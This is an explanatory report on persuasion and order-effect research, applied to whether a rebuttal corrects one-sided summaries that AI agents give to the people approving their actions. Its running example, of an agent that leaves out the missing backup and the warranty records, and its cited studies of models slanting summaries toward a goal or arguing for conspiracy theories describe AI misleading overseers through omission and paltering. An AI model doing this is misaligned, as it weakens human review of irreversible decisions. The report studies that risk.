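# Whether a rebuttal undoes one-sided framing by an AI: the evidence from persuasion research and AI experiments

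## The question and how restored balance can be measured

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run programs, send messages and delete things as well as write text. Agents do much of their work unattended, but at some steps they ask a person to decide, and much of what that person knows about the step comes from the agent's summary. Selecting and stressing what favours one answer is one-sided framing, even if every statement in the summary is true. The traditional remedy, familiar from courts and committees, is a rebuttal, a later message that answers the first account's claims or supplies what it left out. Researchers can test whether a rebuttal brings people back to a balanced judgment, meaning the judgment they reach when both cases are presented evenly from the start.

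Suppose an AI agent at a kitchen appliance company has spent the week moving customer records from an old database to a new one, and now asks a manager to approve permanently deleting the old one. It gives three true reasons: the old system costs $4,000 a month, its maker no longer fixes its security flaws, and 99.6% of the records are already in the new database. It does not mention that most of the missing 0.4% belong to customers with open warranty claims, or that no backup exists. Before the manager answers, a colleague or another AI tells her both facts. Does she now weigh the deletion as she would have if she had heard everything together, or do the agent's reasons still count for more because they came first and were well written? *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives one reason to worry, citing research in which people agreed with an AI system's decision more readily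 when they saw it before forming their own.

Requests like this are a small part of what agents do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its Claude models, about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude classified the actions, so the figures are rough. But people are likely to keep the irreversible steps for themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing which decisions humans make based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since nobody can approve every action in a long chain. Routine approvals are already passing to software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts,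 and 1,053 paid testers stopped a plainly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. An automated check now handles these approvals by default, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Many of those prompts contain no argument. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A person shown only a command has no account to rebut. The manager's request is more like a plan, and people do seem to engage with plans. Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it proposed.

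### False claims and selected truths

If the agent had falsely told the manager that a full backup exists, the adviser would have to correct the claim by showing the manager the empty folder. In the actual case, the agent said nothing false, so the adviser has to supply the information the agent left out.

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish lying by commission (actively using false statements) from lying by omission (passively leaving out relevant information) and paltering (actively using true statements to convey a misleading impression). The agent's silence about the backup is an omission, while "99.6% of the records" is closer to paltering because it suggests that the migration is virtually finished. Neither label has to imply a motive here. *When intents to educate can misinform* describes inadvertent paltering, in which the speaker does not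 intend to deceive and does not notice that the message misleads. We can therefore ask how an agent's summary affects a reader without first settling what the agent intends.

Language models produce this kind of summary with very little prompting. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations six stipulated facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary to support the person deciding. They did this in 160 scenarios, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that named an institution's goal, such as higher enrolment, without saying how to pursue it. The models included 99.6% of the adverse facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% under the goal. But under the goal, favourable facts moved earlier in all 12 configurations (significantly in 11), and the wording tilted towards the goal in all 12. For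 example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". These scores describe the texts and do not measure how far the summaries move a reader's judgment. Still, such summaries would make the adviser's job harder. If the agent had mentioned the warranty customers and the missing backup in a mild last sentence, the adviser would have no new fact to add and would have to argue that the manager should weigh the known facts differently, which is easier to dispute than "there is no backup".

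How much force do selected truths have on people? Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. When the standard GPT-4o model argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 0–100 scale. When the instructions demanded accurate arguments only, the rise shrank to 4.55 points. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model, held to the facts, did not argue for the theory at all. Where it did argue as instructed, the accurate version kept 64% of the standard model's effect. (About 6% of its claims were still false by the researchers' check, so this is an approximation to truth-only persuasion.)

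Fact-checking also misses selected truths, because a fact-checker cannot flag an accurate claim. Knowledge at Wharton's *Biased news can be more dangerous than fake news on social media* reports a finding by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand that unflagged content that encouraged scepticism about vaccines had 46 times the impact of vaccine misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. That ratio measures total impact, which depends on how many people saw each kind of content as well as how persuasive it was.

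Correcting an account and completing it overlap. *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that debunked claims keep some of their effect because people have already drawn wider inferences from them. A manager who hears that a backup exists may conclude that the whole migration was done carefully. When she learns that there is no backup, she stops believing that claim but may well still think the migration was careful, unless the adviser addresses that conclusion too.

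### Four standards of restored balance

Suppose the manager rates, from 0 to 100, how confident she is that deletion is the right step. She starts at 56, knowing only that the old system is obsolete. Her rating rises to 70 after the agent's summary and falls back to 56 after the adviser's reply. Comparable managers who read both cases side by side, half in each order, average 50.

If restored balance means a return to the manager's earlier view, the rebuttal worked perfectly. This standard is the easiest to apply because each person serves as her own comparison, and Costello and colleagues used it when they measured belief before and after each conversation. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for what the manager learned in between. She did not know about the warranty customers when she said 56, and a sensible person who takes in five new facts need not end exactly where she began.

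Comparing her with people who heard both sides evenly solves that problem, and her view differs from theirs by six points. This comparison follows *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), in which some participants read the arguments for one side of a legal dispute and others, the "jurors", read both. Participants then predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff, and the predictions of those who had read only one side were skewed towards that side.

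Presenting two cases evenly is difficult because cases of equal length can differ greatly in strength, which depends partly on whoever writes them. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a test for questions of value, in which a response is neutral if people on both sides approve of it as highly and as equally as possible. Among 7,434 US participants, responses with one short paragraph for each side drew approval rates that differed by less than 5% on average. The test is a useful check on a text, but it measures approval, not the judgment a reader forms. Both sides might approve of a summary that still sways undecided readers toward one of them.

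Accuracy against a known answer measures only whether people's decisions were right, not how they reached them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) could use this measure in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* because they set the correct answers in advance. Each of 80 volunteers approved or denied 12 agent actions, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. People approved 55% of the forbidden actions when shown only a short description of the next step, 32.5% when shown the full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when shown the same facts assembled into a statement of the consequence.

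Suppose the right answer is to refuse, and the manager approves only when her confidence exceeds 60. At 56 she refuses, as she would have at 50, so an accuracy measure would count her decision as correct even though six points of the agent's influence remain. With a threshold of 55, she would have approved deleting the database. Some decisions also have no known right answer to score against. Whether $4,000 a month is too much to pay for the convenience of a few hundred warranty customers depends partly on the company's priorities.

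Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, and it takes many decisions to assess. If the manager says she is 80% sure on each of twenty requests and is right on sixteen, she is well calibrated; if she is right on ten, she is overconfident. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score also improves when people know more of the answers, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. In Hossain and colleagues' study, it fell from 0.210 with the bare prompt to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the stated consequence. One-sided evidence seems particularly harmful to calibration. In Brenner and colleagues'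 study, participants who saw only one side were more confident than those who saw both, and generally less accurate.

The same rebuttal therefore restores the manager's earlier view and leads her to the right decision, but still leaves her short of a balanced judgment. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) reports a similar result from three experiments, in which negative political information kept shaping people's attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it, even when the correction came immediately. A researcher who measured only whether people still believed the claim would have counted the correction as a success.

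### The residual framing effect

To say how much of the first account's influence survives, one can divide the distance that remains after the rebuttal by the distance the framing created, measuring both from the balanced judgment:

$$r = \frac{\text{judgment after rebuttal} - \text{balanced judgment}}{\text{judgment after framing} - \text{balanced judgment}}$$

For the manager, $r = (56-50)/(70-50) = 6/20 = 0.3$, so the rebuttal removed 70% of the agent's influence. An $r$ of 0 means full restoration, 1 means the rebuttal did nothing, and anything above 1 means it pushed people further in the agent's direction.

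A negative $r$ means the rebuttal overshot. If the adviser had brought the manager down to 44, $r$ would be $-0.3$, and she would be as far below the balanced judgment as she was above it in the first calculation. That is no better than an $r$ of 0.3, because she would have some of the adviser's slant in place of some of the agent's.

The choice of baseline can change even the sign of $r$. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. No group heard both sides evenly, so participants' initial belief has to stand in for the balanced judgment, which makes $r$ about $-0.4$. But the theories were overwhelmingly false, so this overshoot brought people closer to the truth. If a balanced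 hearing would also have lowered their belief, the true $r$ might be near zero or even positive.

Estimating $r$ properly takes three groups: people who hear both cases evenly, people who hear only the first account, and people who hear the first account and then the rebuttal. Errors in measuring any group's judgment affect $r$. If the balanced judgment in the manager's case were really 53, $r$ would be 0.18, and if it were 47, $r$ would be 0.39. When the framing barely moved anyone, the denominator is tiny and $r$ can take almost any value. An average can also hide a split, since the mean would be 56 if half the managers returned to 50 and the other half ended up at 62.

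### Units and kinds of evidence

A few statistics recur in this literature:

- *Percentage points* are the plain difference between two percentages: the fall from 55% to 24.2% in forbidden actions approved is 30.8 points, though it is a 56% reduction.
- *Cohen's d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Costello and colleagues' 13.6 points come to 1.19 on a close variant, Hedges' g.
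- The *correlation r* runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measurements go together across people. It shares only its letter with the residual $r$: a correlation of 0.3 is a loose association, and a residual of 0.3 is a surviving share of influence.
- A *95% confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, and a range that includes zero leaves "no effect" open. For those 13.6 points it runs from 12.2 to 15.1. Hossain and colleagues' adjusted difference between the stated consequence and the log was −7.9 points, with a range from −19.7 to 3.8 (a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart), so their data do not settle whether assembling the facts helped.

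The lines of research that bear on this question use different baselines and measures. Studies of argument order, of messages that mention the opposing case and of mock legal disputes usually compare groups that heard different versions. This comes closest to testing whether people end up agreeing with those who heard both sides evenly. Studies of corrections, including those on the continued influence effect (a corrected claim still affecting people's reasoning), tend to use people who never heard the claim as the baseline. Research on advance warnings, measurements of AI persuasion and experiments that rebut an AI after it has argued mostly track how far people's views move from their earlier views, or differ from those of a group that nobody tried to persuade. Experiments where a judge hears one AI argue for an assigned answer (consultancy) or two AIs argue for opposing answers (debate)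 usually measure accuracy, as does work on whether people defer to an AI or to its style. Some of these experiments also record confidence, so calibration can be checked.

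## Models and experiments on hearing the first or the last word

An ideally rational listener would reach the same judgment whichever side spoke first. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability, multiplies the odds of a claim by the strength of each new fact, and the order of multiplication does not change the result. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) calls this property informational path independence. Primacy (giving more weight to what one hears first) and recency (giving more weight to what one hears last) both violate it.

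The ideal listener also knows that speakers choose what to mention, and discounts what they say accordingly. Suppose six facts bear on whether the manager should delete the old database. Each fact has a two-in-three chance of favouring deletion if deletion is right, and a one-in-three chance if it is wrong. The manager starts out 50% confident that deletion is right, and the agent reports three facts, all favouring it. If she treats them as a random sample, each one doubles the odds that deletion is right, which raises them to 8 to 1 and her confidence to 89%.

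But suppose she knows that the agent looked through all six facts and picked three that suited its request. Then she has learned only that at least three of the six were favourable. The chance of that is 90% if deletion is right and 32% if it is wrong, so her confidence that deletion is right should rise from 50% to about 74%. If she is also sure that the agent would have mentioned a fourth favourable fact if it had found one, she can infer that the other three are unfavourable, and her confidence should stay at 50%.

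Now the adviser reveals two of the three unfavourable facts. The manager who had already inferred them doesn't change her judgment. The manager who took the agent's facts for a random sample falls from 89% to 67%, still 17 points above the balanced judgment of 50%. Her residual framing effect is $r = 0.43$. This doesn't depend on the order of the messages, since she would also reach 67% if the adviser had spoken first. An incomplete rebuttal can therefore leave a good part of the framing in place even when the listener gives both speakers equal weight. If the adviser reveals all three facts, both managers end at 50%.

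Real listeners may also be unsure which starting assumptions to use, and this can produce primacy. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* models a person who begins with several possible sets of assumptions and keeps only some of them after each message. She then interprets the second message using only the sets she kept after the first. A manager who begins unsure whether the agent is careful or careless might drop "careless" after reading a tidy summary, and then see the missing backup as a rare slip. If she had heard about the backup first, she might have dropped "careful" instead. The paper proves that only a person who keeps and updates every set of assumptions can be sure of avoiding order effects.

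### The belief-adjustment model

The best-known psychological model of order effects comes from Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief and shifts it a little with each new piece of evidence:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

Here $S_k$ is a person's belief after the $k$-th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $s(x_k)$ is how strong that piece seems to them. $R$ is the reference point they judge it against. When people sort evidence into "for" and "against", $R$ is 0 and the strength runs from −1 to +1.

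The order effects come from the weight $w_k$, which is proportional to the current belief, $S_{k-1}$, for negative evidence and to the room left above it, $1 - S_{k-1}$, for positive evidence. The constants of proportion describe how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn call the weight's dependence on the current belief a contrast effect. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) explains that a larger belief "is discounted by negative information" more than a smaller one and "increased by positive information" less.

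Suppose a person starts at 0.5, is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence (both constants equal 1), and hears two equally strong cases, +0.6 and −0.6. If she hears the favourable case first, her belief can rise by at most 0.5, and it rises by $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, to 0.8. The unfavourable case then lowers it in proportion to its new level, by $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, to 0.32. In the reverse order, her belief falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which leaves 0.8 of room above it, and the favourable case then raises it to 0.68. In both orders, she ends up on the side of the midpoint supported by the case she heard second.

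If we take the average of the two orders, 0.5, as the balanced judgment, the person who heard the favourable case first has an $r$ of $(0.32 - 0.5)/(0.8 - 0.5) = -0.6$, so the rebuttal has moved her well past it. A rebuttal of strength 0.375 would have brought her from 0.8 back to 0.5. On this model, people who argue second can succeed with a weaker case.

With full sensitivity, the gap between the two orders always equals the product of the opposing cases' strengths, here $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so order should matter more when the cases are stronger. It shouldn't matter when both cases point the same way. For instance, favourable cases of 0.6 and 0.3 bring the person to 0.86 in either order.

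Experiments support much of this. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and it persisted even after people were trained in the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who have to revise their view of a company's accounts as evidence arrives, and found recency there too. So neither training nor professional experience reliably prevents it. Work with AI offers a hint of the same tendency. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research by Schreiner and colleagues in which people judging a sequence of evidence often gave the latest outcome disproportionate weight. That research concerned outcomes, though, and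 people may treat arguments differently.

### When the model predicts primacy

In the worked example, the person revised her belief after each case. Hogarth and Einhorn call this step-by-step processing. It makes the contrast effect possible because the first case has already moved the belief before the second arrives. If people give only one judgment at the end, and the material is short and simple, the model predicts primacy. The first item tends to set the starting point, and people then make a single adjustment for all the remaining items, which is usually too small. If the material is complicated, people tend to process it step by step even when nobody asks them to, so the model again predicts recency.

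Long sequences can also produce primacy, because people get tired or feel they have heard enough, and so become less sensitive to new evidence. If the person in the example gives the second, unfavourable case only a quarter of her normal attention, it lowers her belief from 0.8 to 0.68 instead of 0.32, and she still favours the first speaker's side. At 62.5% of full attention, the two cases cancel out and she ends at exactly 0.5. These numbers depend on the strengths I chose.

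for the example, but they do show that a moderate loss of attention is enough to turn recency into primacy.

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) tested how much it matters whether people give a judgment between the two messages. In three experiments, 1,124 supporters of homeopathy were asked to read two texts, one about individual studies that favoured it and one about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, everyone who read the texts rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each one. People who read about the consensus last were more likely to reject homeopathy in the end than people who read the texts in the reverse order, by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. In the third experiment, only some participants gave the ratings. Among them, the advantage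 of putting the consensus last was 18 points, but it disappeared (−3 points) among participants who gave no ratings.

The belief-adjustment model would predict this if the ratings pushed people into step-by-step processing. The data also fit the paper's preferred explanation, which is that people who have just called a field of research trustworthy find it awkward to dismiss its overall findings.

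*Dwelling on the bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) reviews related experiments in which people read an argument for a change in behaviour and an argument against it, then rated how likely an average American was to make the change. The first argument had less effect on their final rating when they also gave a rating right after reading it. Asking the manager for her view after the agent's summary may not always help the adviser, though. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through, and it affected their final one. The difference may be commitment. People have little reason to defend a guess about the average American, but they may defend a verdict because it is their own position on the question at issue. A manager's "approved, pending comments" seems much closer to a verdict than to a guess.

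### Careful thought about the first message

The belief-adjustment model treats a belief as a number that evidence raises or lowers, and it leaves out what people think while they read. A rival account focuses on that thinking. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, argue that people who think hard about a first message form an attitude strong enough to resist the second. These people connect the claims to what they already know and add reasons of their own, which they can then use to answer the other side. People who barely think about the first message have no strong attitude to defend, so the latest message influences them more.

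Haugtvedt and Wegener ran two experiments in which people read two opposing messages. They varied the order of the messages and how relevant the topic was to the reader, since people think harder about things that affect them. The first message had more influence on the final judgment when the topic was personally relevant, and the second had more when it was not.

This casts doubt on the common intuition that a diligent reviewer is safer than a careless one. If the manager studies the agent's one-sided summary closely, works out why an unpatched system is dangerous and pictures what the team could do with $4,000 a month, she may be harder for the adviser to persuade than a colleague who skimmed it. Her diligence would still help her notice gaps in the summary, though the experiments did not set out to test this.

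Leonard Adelman, a decision researcher, used the US Army's own simulator to study officers who operate Patriot air defence systems. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, he reports that experienced officers interpreted the same information differently when it arrived in a different order, and could reach different conclusions from it. They went with the first information if they could explain away the latest, and otherwise with the latest. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* generalises the idea: an early piece of information can strengthen or discredit a later one by changing how people interpret it, so the effects of the two do not simply add up.

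Some facts are therefore much more useful to the adviser than others. If the agent's summary has suggested that the migration is virtually finished, the manager can tell herself that the missing 0.4% of records are probably duplicates or test entries, but she would find it hard to explain away an empty backup folder.

Most order experiments compare only the two orders with each other, which gives the total gap but not its source. Burns and colleagues also compared each order with ratings of the same item on its own. Across three earlier studies and two new experiments, they found that negative material affected people's responses to later positive material more than the reverse. The belief-adjustment model can reproduce this pattern only if the negative items lie further from people's initial opinion than the positive ones. The finding suggests that a rebuttal may do better when it warns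 against something the AI recommended than when it defends something the AI attacked. If the agent had argued that the old database was a security disaster, for example, an adviser who replied that the risk was small would have the harder job.

### Delay between the messages and before the decision

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion", but when Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale examined the effect of order in a 1957 book, the results were inconsistent. *Primacy/Recency Effects* recounts that many studies found primacy, others found recency and some found neither.

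Norman Miller and Donald Campbell suspected that timing explained part of the confusion. For *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements* (1959), they edited the transcript of a real trial in which the plaintiff sought damages over a defective vaporizer. According to LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they gathered the material supporting the plaintiff into one block and the material supporting the defendant into another. Some people heard the plaintiff's block first and others the defendant's. The second block followed either immediately or a week later, and people gave their judgment either straight after it or after another week, which made four schedules, each in two orders.

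Their reasoning started from the forgetting curve: people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Imagine that each case has an influence of 100 when people have just heard it. The first case leaves a slightly more durable impression, so its influence falls to 50 after one week and 40 after two, while that of the second falls to 40 after one week. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Miller and Campbell found:

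| Gap between the cases | Gap before judgment | Influence of first case | Influence of second case | What Miller and Campbell found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 100 | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | 50 | 40 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 50 | 100 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 40 | 40 | No clear order effect |

Recency appeared when the second case was fresh and the first was a week old. Primacy appeared when people heard both cases together and then waited, so that both had faded and only the first case's durability still made a difference. These results rule out a rule that the first or the last word always has more influence. The experiment used a single trial and a single length of delay, however, so it provides little evidence about gaps of an hour or a month.

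Dennis Chong and James Druckman extended the question to politics in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010). They use "frame" to mean a message that stresses one consideration in a political question, which is close to one-sided framing as defined above. One of their two experiments concerned the Patriot Act, which widened the US government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. One frame stressed the threat of terrorism, and the opposing frame stressed civil liberties. Some participants saw both frames at once, and others saw them in separate sessions.

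When people received the opposing frames together, the frames cancelled out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier frame had decayed. People who had received the same messages therefore ended up with different opinions depending on the timing, which counts against the hope that public debate corrects itself over time. *What a Difference a Day Made*, an experiment on news framing with 1,324 participants, also found that the most recent of several competing frames had the strongest effect. Repeating a frame could strengthen its effect if the second exposure came soon after the first.

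Chong and Druckman found an important exception. They asked some participants to assess, while reading, how each statement changed their support for the law, and asked others to pay attention to the style of the statements. Participants who formed an opinion while reading held on to it and gave more weight to the earlier frame. The others mostly followed the latest frame.

This finding probably doesn't conflict with Hogarth and Einhorn's model, in which judging along the way produces recency. Their model describes how the second message affects a belief that the first has just changed, and it has no term for forgetting. Over a week or two, people forget most of the arguments they read, but they may well remember a conclusion they drew at the time. So a judgment between the two messages could make a rebuttal more effective if it arrives within minutes, but less effective if it arrives a week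 later. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would take an experiment that uses the same materials throughout and varies both whether people make a judgment in between and how long the rebuttal is delayed.

### When a later rebuttal should win, draw or lose

The adviser has the best chance when the manager skims the agent's summary on Monday, thinks no more about it, and hears the warning about the backup the following Monday, just before she decides. By then her memory of the summary has faded, she has never worked out arguments for it, and the warning is fresh. She may even overcorrect, with a negative $r$, and refuse a deletion that would be sensible once someone had copied the warranty records across.

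Order is least likely to matter when a reader sees both cases in one sitting and decides straight away. Miller and Campbell found no clear order effect under those conditions, and Chong and Druckman found that frames presented simultaneously cancelled each other out. The belief-adjustment model, however, predicts some advantage for the first text if the texts are short and simple and the reader waits until the end to judge, and an advantage for the last text if she revises her view after each.

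The rebuttal is likely to fail if the manager has thought carefully about the summary and reached a conclusion before the adviser speaks, particularly if the summary has given her a way to explain away the adviser's facts. It may also fail if she hears both sides together on Monday but signs off a week later, as in Miller and Campbell's second schedule. The adviser could guard against this by repeating the objection on the day of the decision.

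Many real cases mix these conditions. A manager might study the summary closely, which favours the agent, and hear the adviser a week later, just before deciding, which favours the adviser. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that an opinion formed through close study lasts through the delay, but the size of each effect varies with the material, so nobody can just add them up.

### Short matched texts and an AI's long case

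Order experiments usually match the two messages in length and strength, because otherwise the effect of a stronger text could look like an order effect. This is good design for studying order, but it removes the advantage people worry about most with an AI, which is that it may make the stronger case. Suppose the agent makes a case of strength 0.9 and the adviser, who has had ten minutes to prepare, manages a reply of −0.3. In the belief-adjustment model, a manager who starts at 0.5 ends at about 0.67 if the adviser speaks last and 0.94 if the agent does. Speaking last therefore helps the adviser by 0.27, but the manager ends up closer to the agent's side in either order.

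The average of the two orders is also a weak measure of balanced judgment, because it includes whatever the agent gained from having more time and better prose than the adviser. Compared with that average, 0.80, a manager at 0.67 appears to have overcorrected. If two equally able advocates had prepared the cases, the average might have been 0.5, and by that standard the manager at 0.67 is still under a good deal of the agent's influence.

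Unequal length is a separate problem. Miller and Campbell's trial material was fairly long, but both sides had a comparable share of it. An agent that has worked with the manager all week may have sent her dozens of updates before it asks for approval, while the adviser may send only one message. Hogarth and Einhorn's account of flagging attention suggests that the manager would have largely stopped paying attention by the time the adviser writes. But a single objection after a week of routine updates might stand out. Experiments with matched pairs of texts cannot show which happens.

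Participants in these experiments also couldn't question the message. A manager can ask the agent whether the remaining 0.4% of records matter, and it can answer that doubt before the adviser has said anything. If she then works out the rest of the argument herself, the conversation may produce the careful, one-sided thinking that made people resist the second message in Haugtvedt and Wegener's experiments. The experimenters also gave everyone a second message, whereas a manager who is satisfied with the agent's answers may never ask for one.

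## Experiments comparing one-sided and two-sided messages

An agent asking the manager for approval can raise a doubt before she does, and explain in the same message why she needn't worry. Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions the opposing case. A two-sided message is refutational if the speaker also answers that case, and non-refutational if the speaker only mentions it. In both kinds, the speaker wants a particular answer and chooses which objections the listener hears.

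### The Army's radio programmes

In early 1945, US Army commanders worried that soldiers expected a quick end to the war. Three psychologists working for the War Department, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, tested two radio programmes meant to reduce this optimism. In both, a commentator concluded that defeating Japan would take at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided programme lasted 15 minutes and covered only the difficulties, such as the distances in the Pacific and the size of the Japanese army. The two-sided programme contained the same material plus four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (Schramm, 1960) reprints the psychologists' account.

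Eight platoons heard each programme during their weekly orientation hour, and eight more heard neither. The soldiers filled in anonymous questionnaires before and after, without knowing that they were in an experiment. The researchers matched each man's two questionnaires by details such as date of birth, which left 625 men in the sample.

Overall, the extra four minutes made no difference. The share of men who expected the Pacific war to last more than a year and a half rose from 37% to 59% among those who heard the one-sided programme and from 38% to 59% among those who heard the two-sided one (Severin and Tankard, *Communications Theories*, 1979). Among men who heard neither, it fell from 36% to 34%.

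The researchers had expected the result to depend on the listener, so they divided the men by initial estimate and schooling. The table shows the percentage who lengthened their estimate by at least six months minus the percentage who shortened it, after subtracting the same figure for men who heard no programme.

| Soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Initially expected less than two years of war | 36% | 48% |
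| Initially expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

Severin and Tankard draw the usual lesson that one-sided messages work better on people who already agree or have less education, and two-sided messages work better on everyone else. That lesson depends on one small group of soldiers, who account for both reversals in the table. When Hovland and his colleagues divided the soldiers by both characteristics at once, the two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups, by 7, 14 and 15 points. The one-sided programme did better only among men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war, scoring 64% against −3% for the two-sided programme. Only about a quarter of the sample expected a long war and about half had not finished high school, so this group probably had fewer than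 30 men per programme. The researchers put the odds of so large a gap arising by chance at less than one in 100, so it may well be real.

The two-sided programme also had a weakness the researchers had not foreseen. Neither programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, even though the Soviets had announced less than a week before the broadcasts that they would not renew their non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked what the programme had left out, 23% of those who heard the two-sided version named Soviet help, compared with 13% for the one-sided version. Among optimists who were counting on that help, 37% thought the two-sided programme did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided programme. The two-sided version's persuasive advantage was also smaller among these men (7 points) than among other optimists (16 points). Hovland and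 his colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides leads listeners to expect completeness, and is less effective if they notice a gap.

### When listeners heard the other side a week later

Lumsdaine and Irving Janis, another of Hovland's colleagues, later studied a problem much closer to the adviser's. Severin and Tankard describe their experiment, which was published in 1953. Lumsdaine and Janis recorded two programmes arguing that Russia could not produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. The speaker in the one-sided programme argued that the Russians lacked crucial secrets, effective spies and enough industry. The two-sided programme added brief mentions of Russia's uranium mines, its many top scientists and its industrial growth since the war.

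A week later, half of each group heard a different speaker argue that Russia had probably developed the bomb already. This opposing programme included some arguments that the two-sided programme had not mentioned. Everyone then answered a final questionnaire, and the researchers compared the answers with those given several weeks before the first programme. The percentages below are again net changes (those who moved towards the first speaker's view minus those who moved away), not the share of listeners who held that view at the end.

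| First programme | Net change without the opposing programme | Net change with it | Approximate residual framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% | 0.03 |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% | 0.88 |

In the last column, listeners' initial opinions stand in for the balanced judgment, as they did for Costello and colleagues' experiment.

On these figures, a rebuttal almost completely undid the effect of the one-sided programme but barely reduced that of the two-sided one. The one-sided result is roughly what we would expect from Miller and Campbell's work on timing, since the second speaker came a week after the first and was fresher in memory. The two-sided programme remained persuasive despite the same disadvantage. Without the opposing programme, the two were almost equally persuasive, so a study that did not include a rebuttal would have missed the difference that matters most to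 someone planning one.

Lumsdaine and Janis thought that the brief mentions had "inoculated" listeners, an idea that later researchers developed into a theory of resistance to persuasion. Their experiment can't show which part of the programme produced the effect. Listeners may have rehearsed answers to the objections, or simply trusted a speaker who acknowledged them. The experiment also used a single topic and one pair of programmes, so a peculiarity of the recordings could have exaggerated the gap.

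### Answering objections and merely mentioning them

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so its conclusions depend less on one unusual pair of recordings. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (Allen, 1991) tested two predictions. The first, suggested by the Army results, was that the more persuasive kind of message would depend on whether the audience already agreed. The second, the discounting hypothesis, was that two-sided messages would generally be more persuasive, roughly because listeners discount a speaker who seems to be hiding something.

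Allen found that experimenters had been using "two-sided" for both refutational and non-refutational messages. Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages, which were more persuasive than non-refutational ones. Allen judged the results consistent with discounting and inconsistent with the prediction about audiences, which is another reason to be wary of the old textbook lesson.

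Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis, summarised in O'Keefe (2002), *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, found the same split. Refutational messages had an advantage over one-sided messages equivalent to a correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies, while non-refutational messages had a disadvantage equivalent to −0.05 across 65 studies. The 107 comparisons involved 20,111 participants.

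To see how large these correlations are, suppose half the managers who read a one-sided request approve it. If their opinions follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 56% would approve a version that refutes the objections, and a correlation of −0.05 means that about 46% would approve a version that mentions them without answering them.

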